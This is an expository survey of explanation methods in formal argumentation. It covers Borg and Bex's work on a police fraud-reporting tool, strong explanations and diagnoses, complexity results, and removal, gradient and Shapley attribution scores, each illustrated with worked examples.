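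Suppose the police form also records that the headphones don't seem fake. R8 then produces an argument for "not fraud". This argument and the one for fraud attack each other, as in the Nixon diamond, so there are two preferred extensions. If the buyer asks why fraud isn't sceptically accepted, the answer is that they paid and the headphones don't seem fake. That is a poor reason to doubt fraud when the headphones never arrived, so the explanation is useful because it exposes a mistake in R8, which should apply only if something has been delivered. Alternatively, the rule writers could rank R6 above R8, since the simplified version of ASPIC+ that Scheffers describes lets them decide which rule wins. Borg and Bex wrote R8 for illustration, so the mistake isn't evidence of a fault in the police's own rules. The example does show how naming the responsible argument can help someone contest a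 decision, or help the people who maintain the rules.

The buyer whose seller gave a genuine address needs a different kind of explanation. No rule leads from those facts to fraud, so there is no argument for fraud and no attackers to list. Borg and Bex's definition assumes that at least one argument for the rejected conclusion exists. For other cases they refer to their earlier work, which lists the rules that could have produced the conclusion and the facts that were missing. From such a list, the buyer could learn that false contact details would have led to a conclusion of fraud. Complainants who get a disappointing answer probably need this kind of explanation most, because a consistent report will seldom produce arguments on both sides.

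### Necessary and sufficient arguments

Lists of defenders and attackers can get long, so Borg and Bex shorten them by asking which arguments were necessary and which were sufficient. They consider only relevant arguments, meaning those that attack or defend the topic argument, directly or indirectly, and don't attack themselves.

For an accepted argument A, the definitions are:

- A set of relevant arguments is sufficient if it has no internal attacks and defends both A and its own members against every attacker.
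- A relevant argument is necessary if every admissible set that contains A also contains it.

In the accommodation example, sufficiency adds little new, since the smallest sufficient sets are Fan and Toni's compact explanations without A, but necessity adds more. No defender is necessary, because {E} and {D, F} share no member. From an empty list of necessary defenders, a student who sees only E would learn that the half-price offer at the Ritz needn't overturn the recommendation. The student wouldn't learn, however, that losing D and E together would leave the John Howard question unanswered.

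For a rejected argument A, any set of relevant arguments that includes a direct attacker is sufficient, because accepting that attacker rules A out. An indirect attacker can also be sufficient if no other argument breaks the chain between it and A, or if the set also counters any argument that does. A relevant argument is necessary if removing it from the framework would make A accepted. For the John Howard question, D and E are each sufficient for rejection, and neither is necessary because removing one leaves the other.

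The removal test gives "necessary" a different meaning for rejected arguments. For an accepted argument, the necessary arguments are exactly the ones that all the sufficient sets share. One of Borg and Bex's examples shows that this fails for rejection. An argument P attacks the topic argument, and Q and R protect P by attacking its attackers, which attack them back. {P} and {Q, R} are each sufficient for the rejection, so the sufficient sets have no member in common. Yet P, Q and R are all necessary, since removing any one of them gets the topic argument accepted. Readers will wonder how Q can be necessary when P is enough. P needs Q's protection, but a bare list of necessary arguments leaves this out.

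### Giving facts or rules instead of arguments

Borg and Bex allow an explanation to list only the premises of the arguments, or only their rules, because a complainant has no use for the labels of a dozen arguments. For the missing headphones, the premises are that the buyer paid, that the seller didn't deliver, and that the seller gave false contact details. The rules are R3 and R6. Borg and Bex would give citizens the premises, because citizens enter this kind of information. They would give police analysts the argument labels, because analysts probably know what the labels stand for. Someone who wants to challenge the policy rather than the facts would need the rules.

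The order of the steps affects the result. The nine rules allow three arguments for fraud, based on a fake product, missing contact details and false contact details. None of them is necessary, since either of the others would be enough. But all three rely on the buyer having paid, so payment is a necessary fact. A program that looked for necessary arguments first and then listed their premises would miss it. Borg and Bex therefore break the arguments down into facts before checking what the sufficient sets have in common.

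### Shortening the answer when there are 35 extensions

To show what this achieves, Borg and Bex put all five basic facts and their opposites into the system at once, such as that the buyer paid and didn't pay, and that the seller delivered and didn't deliver. This produces a framework of 20 arguments with 35 preferred extensions. Ten contain an argument for fraud and 25 contain an argument for "not fraud".

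Choosing one fact from each of the five pairs gives 2⁵ = 32 consistent stories. In three of them, the buyer paid, nothing arrived, the contact details were missing or false, and the product supposedly doesn't seem fake. R6 and R8 then lead to opposite conclusions, so each of these three stories has two extensions instead of one, which brings the total to 35.

Showing a citizen all these extensions would explain nothing. Listing the defenders in each extension hardly helps, because it produces 10 explanations for fraud and 26 for "not fraud". Keeping only those that contain no smaller explanation leaves 5 for fraud and 9 for "not fraud". Keeping only those with the fewest facts leaves 1 and 4, but the one for fraud covers undelivered goods without contact details and leaves out fake products.

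Some of the remaining explanations also contain irrelevant facts. One explanation of fraud by a fake product mentions that the seller gave contact details, which has nothing to do with the product. This fact counts as a defender because of a chain of four attacks:

1. The fact that the seller gave contact details attacks the claim that there were none.
2. That claim attacks the argument for fraud from false contact details.
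3. The argument from false contact details attacks the "not fraud" argument from R8.
4. The argument from R8 attacks the argument for fraud from a fake product.

A chain with an even number of attacks counts as a defence, even if it runs through arguments that the extension rejects. Fan and Toni's longer explanations included the expired hotel offer because of the same weakness. But this definition makes defenders easy to compute. Once the extensions are known, Borg and Bex's algorithm finds defenders by following the attacks backwards in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the graph. The algorithm doesn't find all the sufficient sets.

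Necessity and sufficiency give a much shorter answer:

| Conclusion | Smallest sufficient sets of facts | Necessary facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | the buyer paid, the seller delivered and the product seems fake; or the buyer paid, the seller did not deliver and gave no contact details | the buyer paid |
| Not fraud | the buyer did not pay | none |

This is an improvement on 36 explanations, and Borg and Bex point out that it lets the police refer to the specific part of the law behind a conclusion. However, the first row leaves out false contact details, only because that route to fraud takes four facts and the others take three. This omission matters because a false identity is one of the few things that Article 326 names explicitly. Keeping every sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set would restore false contact details, but make the answer slightly longer.

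The example is also strange, because nobody reports having both paid and not paid. The 35 extensions cover every possible complaint at once, and the short answer describes the rules rather than anyone's case. A regulator could use that answer to check what the rules require. It would not help the buyer of the headphones, because all four facts in that report are necessary and the explanation gets no shorter.

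The nine rules make payment necessary for fraud, but Article 326 does not. Someone who is deceived by a false identity into handing over information or taking on a debt can be a victim without paying anything. An explanation can therefore describe the program accurately even though the program represents the law poorly. But when the explanation is as short as "no fraud without payment", a lawyer can easily spot the discrepancy.

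### Why one conclusion and not another?

People often want to know why they got one outcome rather than another they had expected. Borg and Bex (2024) leave such contrastive explanations to future work, but their framework already suggests how to build one. It would contain the arguments that appear both in the explanation of why the actual outcome is accepted and in the explanation of why the expected one is rejected.

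This works well for the student residence. D, E and F explain its acceptance, and D and E explain the rejection of the John Howard question. The overlap is D and E, so someone who asks "why the residence and not the John Howard?" is told that the hotel is noisy and expensive, but not that the Ritz is full. If they ask about the Ritz instead, the overlap is E and F. The alternative they ask about determines which reasons they get, so there is no need to count or weigh the reasons. The example reflects a general theorem in the paper: every defender of an accepted argument also helps to explain the rejection of at least one of its direct attackers.

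The overlap is less helpful for the headphones. Suppose there is evidence both that the seller's contact details were false and that they were genuine, and the buyer asks about an extension that accepts fraud. The arguments for fraud and for "not fraud" agree that the buyer paid, that nothing arrived and that the seller gave contact details. They disagree only on whether the details were false, which is what the buyer needs to hear. But the overlap contains the whole argument for fraud, with all four of its premises. Comparing the premises of the two rival arguments would isolate the one that matters. (Quantitative methods handle the same kind of question by comparing scores.)

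### Do explanations increase trust in the advice?

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer, Bex and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2024) reports two experiments with a mock version of the police tool, both using representative samples. According to an earlier conference abstract, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021), the researchers randomly assigned participants to different explanations, gave everyone the same recommendation and then let them choose whether to file a report.

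The first experiment had 717 participants and compared explanations of the procedure, explanations of the reasons and a combination of the two. All three increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second had 1,005 participants and tested a "directive" explanation, which gives specific instructions for getting the outcome a person wants. The researchers conclude that any form of explanation makes people's beliefs, intentions and actions more trusting. They suggest that citizens may be responding to the government's effort to explain itself, regardless of what the explanation contains.

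When Utrecht University announced the first experiment, it emphasized specific reasons, which supposedly increased trust substantially. The published conclusion is broader, that people trust the advice more after any explanation. If so, higher trust is no evidence that necessary facts explain better than a long list of defenders or a paragraph about procedure. And because everyone got the same recommendation, the experiments can't show whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad, which justified trust requires.

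Explanations seem to have less effect on police officers than on citizens. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement, and that explanations had no effect on their trust. The results for citizens therefore may not hold for police analysts, Borg and Bex's other intended audience.

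### How much of a success is this?

In *Can We Move Argumentative XAI into the Research & Innovation Mainstream?*, Kampik, Rago and colleagues (2025), who work in the field themselves, see no major real-world successes for argumentative explanations in commercial products, the public sector or other sciences. They attribute this partly to a lack of software that relies substantially on argumentation, and even call such software "non-existent".

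That claim is too strong, because the police tool has been running in a public service since 2019 and uses argumentation to choose which questions to ask. Kampik and colleagues themselves mention the fraud reporting system among the field's applications. Their claim is better supported when it comes to explanations. According to the Algorithm Register, the tool is meant to produce more complete reports and reduce follow-up questions, but the register gives no figures for either. It also states that the research organisation TNO studied whether people could understand and use the tool, and that the police followed its recommendations on language and design. None of this shows that explaining conclusions through arguments has helped anyone.

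Kampik and colleagues also complain that there are few user studies, and that researchers often pursue mathematical properties, such as minimal sets of arguments, without asking whether users want them. The criticism applies to necessity and sufficiency too. These two notions make explanations shorter, and Borg and Bex cite research suggesting that people usually prefer simpler ones, but we don't yet know whether a fraud victim understands more from one necessary fact than from four ordinary ones.

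An explanation also depends on sensible rules, which are hard to write. Scheffers gave five researchers in AI and law 75 minutes to start building a fraud system of this kind. Two of them could use ChatGPT, in its December 2025 version. It helped them start, but the rules it wrote were too specific to the sample complaints. The three without it struggled to decide how much evidence was enough. For example, an offer that is too good to be true makes fraud more likely without proving it. They wanted to attach a number to such clues, but the tool allowed only rules and preferences between rules.

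## Holding a conference online: the smallest parts of a debate that settle an argument

Borg and Bex shortened the police explanations by keeping only arguments that suffice for a conclusion, but a sufficient set must still contain an answer to every objection to its members. Ulbricht and Wallner, in *Strong Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (2021), dropped that requirement and asked which arguments would guarantee a conclusion no matter which of the other arguments came up. Their example is a discussion in 2020 about whether to hold the next academic conference online.

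| Label | Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Online | Hold the conference online, to avoid a superspreader event | none |
| Experience | That is not the same as meeting in person | Online |
| Pandemic | Normally I would agree, but not in 2020 | Experience |
| Flights | I agree with neither of you, because all this flying harms the environment | Experience and Pandemic |
| Small | Our community is small and has little effect on the climate | Flights |

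The only admissible set that contains Online is {Online, Pandemic, Small}. Pandemic attacks Experience, and Small defends Pandemic by attacking Flights. Flights also attacks Experience, but it can't replace Pandemic in the set because no argument attacks Small.

### Why two arguments are enough

A subframework consists of some of the graph's arguments and all the attacks between them. A set of arguments is a strong explanation of a topic argument if the topic argument is credulously accepted in every subframework containing that set, including the full graph.

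{Online, Pandemic} is a strong explanation of Online. Each of the other three arguments can be present or absent, so there are 2³ = 8 versions of the debate to check.

| Version of the debate | Number of versions | An admissible set with Online |
|---|---|---|
| Experience absent | 4 | {Online} |
| Experience present, Flights absent | 2 | {Online, Pandemic} |
| Experience and Flights present, Small absent | 1 | {Online, Flights} |
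| All five arguments present | 1 | {Online, Pandemic, Small} |

The strong explanation can leave out Small because, in the version without it, Flights defeats Pandemic but also attacks Experience, as Pandemic did. An admissible set must defend all its members in the full graph, whereas a strong explanation only has to guarantee that some admissible set in each version contains the topic argument. That set can differ from one version to the next.

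The set {Online, Flights} shows why the test has to cover every version of the debate. If the only other argument is Experience, Flights defeats it and Online is accepted. Adding Small defeats Flights, so Experience stands and Online is rejected. Adding Pandemic as well makes Online accepted again. Because added arguments can reverse an outcome repeatedly, a set that works in one part of the graph may fail in a larger part.

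Ulbricht and Wallner prove that every admissible set containing the topic argument is also a strong explanation of it. The smallest strong explanation is therefore never larger than the smallest such admissible set, though it isn't always smaller. For the student residence, the minimal strong explanations are {A, E} and {A, D, F}, the same as Fan and Toni's compact explanations.

The definition is very permissive, because a strong explanation remains one when arguments are added to it. The whole graph therefore qualifies whenever the topic argument is accepted, and only the minimality requirement keeps out irrelevant arguments. Even a minimal strong explanation can contain an internal attack, as one of Ulbricht and Wallner's examples does, because some members are needed only when a certain further argument is present and others only when it is absent. Such a set covers both cases, but it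 isn't a line of reasoning that anyone could hold all at once.

Some of the eight versions might also be impossible in a real debate. Ulbricht and Wallner studied this problem in *Strongly Accepting Subframeworks* (2022) for arguments built from rules and assumptions. Suppose the case for going online assumes that no venue is available. Someone objects that the conference is in August and the university hall is open then. But under another rule, the hall closes every August, so the objection's own assumption that it is August leads to its refutation. The assumption about venues, the rule leading from it to going online, and the rule about August are therefore enough to secure the conclusion. But on the graph, these three ingredients produce no argument about the hall, and adding the objection without its refutation defeats the case for going online. Removing arguments one by one can thus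 test an explanation against debates that could never occur.

### Keeping an argument rejected

No admissible set contains a rejected argument, so *Explaining Non-Acceptability in Abstract Argumentation* (Saribatur, Wallner and Woltran, 2020) proposes a different kind of explanation, the strongly rejecting subframework. This is a part of the graph that keeps the topic argument from being credulously accepted, whichever of the remaining arguments are added.

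In the conference debate, Pandemic alone is enough to rule out Experience. Only Flights attacks Pandemic, but Flights also attacks Experience, so no admissible set can use Flights to defend Experience.

Now suppose that the person who mentions flights objects only to Pandemic. The attacks then run in a chain, Small → Flights → Pandemic → Experience, which has the same shape as the opening example of Saribatur and colleagues. Adding the arguments one at a time changes the status of Experience at every step:

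| Arguments present | Status of Experience |
|---|---|
| Experience | accepted |
| Experience, Pandemic | rejected |
| Experience, Pandemic, Flights | accepted |
| Experience, Pandemic, Flights, Small | rejected |

Pandemic is no longer enough, since Flights can defeat it and restore Experience. The set {Small, Pandemic} is enough to keep Experience rejected however the rest of the graph is filled in, because Small defeats Flights whenever Flights appears. Removing that attack would also make Small essential to a strong explanation of Online.

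{Small, Pandemic} is a strongly admissible set, meaning its defence traces back to unattacked arguments without circularity. Saribatur and colleagues prove that any strongly admissible set that attacks an argument strongly rejects that argument. The grounded extension is the largest strongly admissible set, so every argument it attacks has an explanation of this kind.

Under grounded semantics, an unresolved conflict can also be the reason for a rejection. In the larger Nixon diamond, where both Nixon arguments attack X and X attacks Y, explaining why Y is rejected requires X and both Nixon arguments. Without one of the Nixon arguments, the other would have no attacker, so it would defeat X and Y would be accepted. An explanation containing conflicting arguments is appropriate here because their conflict keeps Y from being accepted.

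### What would have to go

Niskanen and Järvisalo (2020) study diagnoses alongside these explanations in *Smallest Explanations and Diagnoses of Rejection in Abstract Argumentation*. A diagnosis is a set of arguments whose removal would get the topic argument accepted. Fan and Toni's explanations of rejected arguments are minimal diagnoses, and an argument that Borg and Bex call necessary for a rejection is a diagnosis with one member.

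In the chain, {Small} and {Pandemic} are both diagnoses of the rejection of Experience. Removing Pandemic removes the attack on Experience, and removing Small lets Flights defeat Pandemic. Any explanation of a rejection must contain at least one argument from every diagnosis. Otherwise, removing the diagnosis would leave the explanation intact, and the topic argument would have to be both accepted and rejected. The explanation of Experience's rejection therefore needs both Small and Pandemic.

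The difference matters to someone who wants to challenge an outcome. For the John Howard question, {D}, the objection that the hotel is noisy, is a smallest explanation of the rejection. Proving that the hotel is quiet would not overturn the rejection, because the hotel is also expensive (E). The only minimal diagnosis, {D, E}, shows that both objections must be removed.

### How hard is it to find the smallest explanation?

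Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. The table gives results for credulous acceptance under admissible sets. A "version" is again the graph with some arguments left out, and *k* is a chosen maximum size.

| Task | Class | What the class means here |
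|---|---|---|
| Check that a set is admissible | P | The number of steps grows only polynomially |
| Decide whether a diagnosis with at most *k* arguments exists | NP-complete | A "yes" has evidence that is quick to check |
| Check an explanation of a rejection | coNP-complete | A "no" has such evidence: a version in which the argument is accepted |
| Check that an explanation of a rejection is also minimal | DP-complete | The task combines an NP question with a coNP question |
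| Decide whether an explanation of a rejection with at most *k* arguments exists | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Some set has to pass a test in every version |
| Check a strong explanation of an acceptance | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Every version has to contain some suitable admissible set |
| Check that a strong explanation of an acceptance is also minimal | D₂ᵖ-complete | The task combines a Σ₂ᵖ question with a Π₂ᵖ question |

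Explaining an acceptance is harder than explaining a rejection because of the order of "every" and "some". Confirming a rejection means checking that every candidate set fails in every version, which can be done as one long search. Confirming an acceptance means finding some successful set for every version, and these two steps can't be combined in the same way. In *Computing Smallest MUSes of Quantified Boolean Formulas* (2022), Niskanen, Mustonen and colleagues think that deciding whether an acceptance has a small strong explanation is probably complete for Σ₃ᵖ, one level higher again, but they leave the question open.

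These classes describe the worst case, and running times in practice are more encouraging. Saribatur and colleagues tested their program on 211 rejected arguments in graphs from a 2019 competition for argumentation software. The graphs had between 7 and 10,000 arguments, with a median of 475. With a limit of 15 minutes per argument, the program found a smallest explanation for roughly 50 to 95 of the 211, depending on the semantics and on whether the explanation consisted of attacks or of defeated arguments. It solved up to 70 almost instantly. None of the smallest explanations it found had more than six elements.

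That last result was partly an effect of which cases the program could finish. Niskanen and Järvisalo translated the problem into a logical formula that combines the rules for an admissible set containing the topic argument with one statement per argument that the argument is present. If the topic argument is rejected, the formula is contradictory, and the smallest set of presence statements that keeps it contradictory gives the smallest explanation. With a limit of 30 minutes, their method solved over 80% of 211 cases from the same competition, while the older program solved about 40% when looking for arguments and 20% when looking for attacks. Some of the newly solved cases had smallest explanations with more than 4,000 elements. All the smallest explanations with more than 50 elements came from one family of artificially constructed graphs, so explanations of that length may be rare in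 practice.

For acceptance, Niskanen and colleagues found smallest strong explanations for all 324 test questions under admissible sets, each in less than 1,000 seconds. The best result with a different logic solver was 221 within an hour, so the choice of solver mattered a great deal. The theoretically harder task was feasible on these graphs.

If the grounded extension contains the topic argument, it is a strong explanation that takes only polynomial time to compute, but it can be long and include irrelevant arguments. A small strongly admissible set is a compromise. Dvořák and Wallner prove in *Computing Strongly Admissible Sets* that finding the smallest one is NP-hard and that even approximating its size is hard. *Tractable algorithms for strong admissibility* (2024) presents two polynomial-time algorithms that find relatively small ones instead. A system that interviews people, such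 as the police tool, has a related problem, because it must work out whether facts it doesn't yet have could change the conclusion. In *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+* (2025), Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues found their algorithms for this kind of problem fast enough on real-world data for online use.

### Answering with part of the graph

In *Question-Based Explainability in Abstract Argumentation*, Besnard and three colleagues object to using lists of arguments as explanations, because a semantics already selects arguments and selecting more may not explain much. Their explanations instead give the reader a drawing of part of the graph and a simple check to perform on it. A formal grammar generates the questions that these explanations answer. The questions all begin "Why do we have" and can include a contrast, as in "Why do we have Pandemic accepted and not Flights?"

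Two drawings can help explain why {Online, Pandemic, Small} is admissible. The first shows the three arguments and any attacks between them, so the reader can check that there are none. The second adds their attackers, Experience and Flights, and the attacks between the set and those attackers, so the reader can check that the set attacks each of them. The second drawing is the whole graph except for the attack from Flights to Experience. The omitted attack is what makes {Online, Pandemic} a strong explanation, so the drawing can't show why Small is dispensable.

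To explain why Small is accepted, the method removes Small and repeats the test. The test fails because nothing in {Online, Pandemic} attacks Flights, as Small did. Small is therefore necessary to this admissible set, though not to the strong explanation. For the question about Pandemic and Flights, the method replaces Pandemic with Flights. The drawing then shows Small attacking Flights inside the new set, which rules out that set.

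The method is less useful when an argument has a substitute. A student might ask why D, the noise at the John Howard, is in {A, D, E, F, G}. Removing D leaves an admissible set, so the drawing shows no problem. Besnard and colleagues recognise this and suggest that a system could treat the question as a request to change its answer.

Their check for complete extensions, which are admissible sets that contain every argument they defend, also has a gap. {A, D, E, F} isn't complete, because it omits G, which has no attackers and so needs no defence. But the check covers only omitted arguments that are two attacks away from the set. G isn't connected to any other argument, so it never appears in the drawing and the check wrongly succeeds.

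Besnard and colleagues judge their explanations by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation, which include giving enough information but not too much. They concede that their drawings often contain unnecessary arguments and sometimes reproduce the entire graph. They also assume that the reader already knows the semantics, which excludes most people who might want to contest a decision. The approach doesn't yet cover grounded or preferred semantics, and as of 2022 they had not yet tested it empirically.

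### Is the smallest explanation the right one?

Only experiments can show whether people like short explanations, but the conference example shows what a short explanation can leave out. {Online, Pandemic} guarantees that the conference goes online, but not why. In the version where someone mentions flights and nobody replies that the community is small, the conference goes online because of flights, and the argument from the pandemic fails. The organisers would need to know which reason prevailed, because the pandemic is a reason to go online in 2020, while flights are a reason to do so every year.

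The participant who raised the flights objection would probably be dissatisfied too, because the shortest explanation includes neither the objection nor the reply to it.

Baumann and Ulbricht (2021), in *Choices and their Consequences*, offer an alternative to searching for the smallest set. They separate the choices that an accepted set depends on from their consequences. Like Liao and van der Torre's minimal labels, this approach suits the Nixon diamond but would give the conference organisers an empty explanation, because their debate involves no choice.

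The guarantee behind a strong explanation also covers only the arguments already in the graph. Objectors can learn from it that repeating Experience or Flights won't change the decision, but not whether a new objection would. For example, if someone points out that hardly anyone attended last year's online conference, this is a new attack on Online, and Pandemic doesn't defend Online against it.

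## Scoring how much each argument contributes

The conference organisers could learn that two arguments were enough to settle their debate, but not which of the two contributed more. Attribution scores address this by giving each argument a number for its effect on the topic argument. Under DF-QuAD, the strength of A, the case for the student residence, falls from 0.5 to 0.383, so the scores should show which arguments lowered it and which kept it from falling further.

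Researchers have proposed several such scores. The three main ones all seem reasonable, but they give different results for which argument matters most, even in a graph this small.

### Three scores for the student residence

The removal score is the simplest. Writing σ(A) for the final strength of A, it compares A's strength with and without an argument X:

removal(X) = σ(A) − σ(A without X)

Without E, only D attacks B and only F attacks C. B and C then rise from 0.125 to 0.25 each, and A falls to 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.28125. The removal score of E is therefore 0.3828125 − 0.28125 = 0.1015625, or about 0.102.

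The gradient score leaves every argument in place and measures how sensitive A is to X's base score. It is the change in A from a tiny increase ε in that base score, divided by ε:

gradient(X) = limit of (σ(A with X's base score raised by ε) − σ(A)) / ε as ε approaches 0

We can calculate each gradient link by link. B falls by 0.25 for each unit that D rises, because B's base score is 0.5 and E's attack halves it. A rises by 0.4375 for each unit that B falls, because A's base score is 0.5 and C's attack leaves 0.875 of it. Multiplying the two gives D a gradient of 0.109. E acts through both B and C, so its gradient is twice as large, 0.219. Raising E's base score from 0.5 to 0.51 would therefore raise A by about 0.0022.

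Shapley scores come from the theory of cooperative games, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide a team's winnings among its members. Start with A on its own and add the other arguments one at a time, noting how much A's strength changes as each one arrives. The Shapley score of X is its average effect over all possible orders. Two of the orders look like this:

| Order of arrival | B | C | D | E | F |
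|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D, E, F | −0.250 | −0.125 | 0.063 | 0.141 | 0.055 |
| D, E, F, B, C | −0.063 | −0.055 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first order, B and C arrive unopposed and do a great deal of damage, which D, E and F then partly repair. In the second, D, E and F arrive when there is nothing to defend A against, so they get no credit. Both rows add up to A's total change of −0.117, apart from rounding. There are 120 orders of these five arguments. (G can join at any point without changing anything.)

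The usual formula groups the orders by the set S of arguments that arrive before X. With n arguments besides A, it is:

Shapley(X) = sum over all S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (σ(A with S and X) − σ(A with S))

Here |S| is the number of arguments in S, and the fraction in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the arguments in S come before X.

| Argument | Removal | Gradient | Shapley |
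|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.102 | 0.219 | 0.071 |
| D and F, each | 0.055 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| B and C, each | −0.055 | −0.109 | −0.130 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of all six | 0.102 | 0.219 | −0.117 |

E has the largest effect by removal and by gradient, but B and C have the largest by Shapley. This is because the removal score measures B's effect only after D and E have reduced its strength to 0.125, while the Shapley score also includes the orders in which B is added before D and E and has its full strength of 0.5.

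The scores also differ in their totals, shown in the bottom row. Only the Shapley scores add up to the actual change in A's strength, a drop of 0.117. The removal scores add up to 0.102, which would wrongly suggest that the other arguments had helped the residence overall.

### Where the scores come from

In 2017, Leila Amgoud, Jonathan Ben-Naim and Srdjan Vesic used Shapley values to score attacks rather than arguments. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2017 measure as taking the strength an argument loses and dividing it among the attacks aimed directly at it. A loses 0.117 to two equally strong attackers, so the attacks from B and C would get 0.059 each. B loses 0.375, so the attacks from D and E would get 0.188 each. The measure covers only direct attacks, so it gives no score for D's effect on A.

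The removal idea dates from 2019, when Delobelle and Villata, in *Interpretability of Gradual Semantics in Abstract Argumentation*, proposed deleting an argument and measuring how much the target's strength changes. They wanted to rank arguments from most helpful to most harmful. Someone defending a position in a debate could then find the argument that hurts it most and look for a reply.

For an argument that is itself under attack, Delobelle and Villata first delete its attackers, so that it counts at full strength. To score B's impact on A, they would delete D and E, which lowers A to 0.1875, and then subtract the 0.4375 that A has without B, which gives −0.25. But deleting E also removes its attack on C, which is unrelated to B. Al Anaissy and colleagues therefore delete only the attacks on B and keep the attackers, which gives −0.219. Their revision also corrects the score of an argument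 that attacks itself. Under one common semantics, such an argument ends at 0.618 instead of 1, yet the original measure gives it an impact of 0 on itself, while the revised one gives −0.382.

*Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) had already defined the corrected version for single arguments as "intrinsic removal". It is useful for judging how damaging an objection is in itself, but it is misleading as an explanation of the actual outcome, because the −0.219 applies to a debate in which nobody replied to B.

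In 2023, Yin, Potyka and Toni made gradients a method of explanation in their own right. Their paper, *Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, adapted them from machine learning, where similar scores measure how much each input affects a model's output. They did this partly because qualitative explanations ignore base scores, which matter in the example of the student with the old guidebook. If we lower E's base score to 0.2 and raise those of D and F, which the student checked in person, to 0.9, E's gradient drops from 0.219 to 0.048, while the gradients of D and F rise from 0.109 to 0.192.

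Yin and colleagues proved that if only one path leads from an argument to the topic, multiplying the argument's gradient by its base score gives exactly the change in the topic's strength when that base score drops to zero. They call this property completeness. For D, the product is 0.109 × 0.5 = 0.055, the same as its removal score. Completeness can fail when there are several paths. E reaches A through both B and C, and the same multiplication gives 0.109 instead of the true 0.102. The error is small here, but in other graphs even the sign can be wrong.

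They ended with case studies of two existing kinds of system, one for detecting fake news and one for recommending films. These show that the method can be applied to real frameworks, but not whether the scores help people who read the news or watch the films.

### What should a good score do?

Kampik and colleagues tried to make the choice between scores more systematic by stating principles that a score might satisfy and testing them under five gradual semantics, for graphs without loops. The main ones are:

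- Contribution existence: if the topic's final strength differs from its base score, at least one other argument has a score other than zero.
- Quantitative contribution existence: the scores of all the other arguments add up to that difference.
- Directionality: an argument with no path to the topic scores zero.
- Local faithfulness: if an argument has a positive score, slightly raising its base score strengthens the topic, and if it has a negative score, this weakens the topic.
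- Counterfactuality: an argument has a positive score exactly when removing it would weaken the topic, and a negative score exactly when removing it would strengthen the topic.

| Principle | Removal | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution existence | under two of the five semantics, not DF-QuAD | under the same two | yes |
| Quantitative contribution existence | no | no | yes |
| Directionality | yes | yes | yes |
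| Local faithfulness | no | yes | no |
| Counterfactuality | yes | no | no |

Kampik and colleagues use a small graph to prove that no score can meet every requirement. In our illustration of that graph, a review calls the residence lively. This supports one argument for living there, that it is easy to make friends, and two arguments against, that it is noisy and that the kitchen is always crowded. These three arguments have a base score of 0, so their strength depends entirely on the review. The residence again has a base score of 0.5.

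If the review's base score is 0.8, the residence's final strength is 0.42. Without the review it would be 0.5, so the removal score is −0.08. But the gradient is +0.3, because making the review more credible would help the residence. As the review's base score rises, the combined effect of the two objections grows quickly at first and then levels off, while the effect of the single supporting argument keeps growing. If the review were completely certain, attack and support would cancel out and the residence would return to 0.5. Counterfactuality therefore requires the review to have a negative score, while local faithfulness requires a positive one.

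Both scores are correct, but they suit different purposes. A student who wonders whether the review harmed the residence needs the removal score, while a warden considering whether to ask the reviewer for more detail needs the gradient.

Contribution existence fails in a more worrying way. Suppose two arguments of strength 1 attack the residence, one that it is full and the other that the fire service has closed it. Under DF-QuAD, the residence's strength falls from 0.5 to 0. Removing either objection changes nothing because the other is enough, so both have a removal score of 0. Both gradients are also 0. A student given these scores would conclude that nothing was responsible for the rejection. The Shapley scores are −0.25 each, which is surely the better answer.

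Even where the principle holds, removal scores can become too small to be useful. Kampik and colleagues keep adding supporters of strength 1 to a topic with a base score of 0.5, under the quadratic energy semantics. With ten supporters, the topic reaches 0.995. Each supporter's Shapley score is about 0.05, a tenth of the rise, but its removal score and gradient are both only about 0.001, because the other nine supporters already bring the topic close to its maximum strength.

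The same paper also applies the scores to a film rating based on reviews. Arguments about the directing and acting support the film, and an argument about the writing attacks it. The acting argument has a removal score of 0.051 and a gradient of 0.176, and the writing argument has −0.004 and −0.21. The writing argument therefore has the smallest effect in the whole graph by removal and the largest by gradient. Its base score is only 0.02, so it barely lowers the rating now, but the rating would fall if critics took it more seriously.

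Some of the principles come close to restating a score's definition. The quantitative version of counterfactuality requires a score to equal the topic's strength with the argument minus its strength without it. This is the removal formula, so removal passes and every other score fails. Kampik and colleagues recognise this problem for intrinsic removal, and decline to invent a principle for it because the principle would be tailor-made. I therefore read their table as they present it, as a guide to which score fits which use, rather than as a ranking.

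They also tried requiring nearby arguments to matter more than distant ones that act through them. No score satisfied this requirement, though they left one combination of score and semantics unresolved. The requirement is probably a bad one anyway, because an objection may be so thoroughly refuted that removing it makes hardly any difference, while removing the refutation would make the objection effective again.

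### Scoring several arguments at once

People rarely contribute just one argument to a debate, and reasons often work together. The simplest extension is to remove a whole set of arguments and see what happens to the topic. For the residence, this gives:

| Set removed | Score of the set | Sum of the separate removal scores |
|---|---|---|
| D and F | 0.102 | 0.109 |
| D and E | 0.195 | 0.156 |
| B and C | −0.117 | −0.109 |

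D and E score higher together than the sum of their separate scores because both reply to the question about the John Howard. If one is removed, the other still weakens B, so neither gets full credit when scored alone. D and F reply to different questions, and their joint score is slightly less than the sum of their separate scores.

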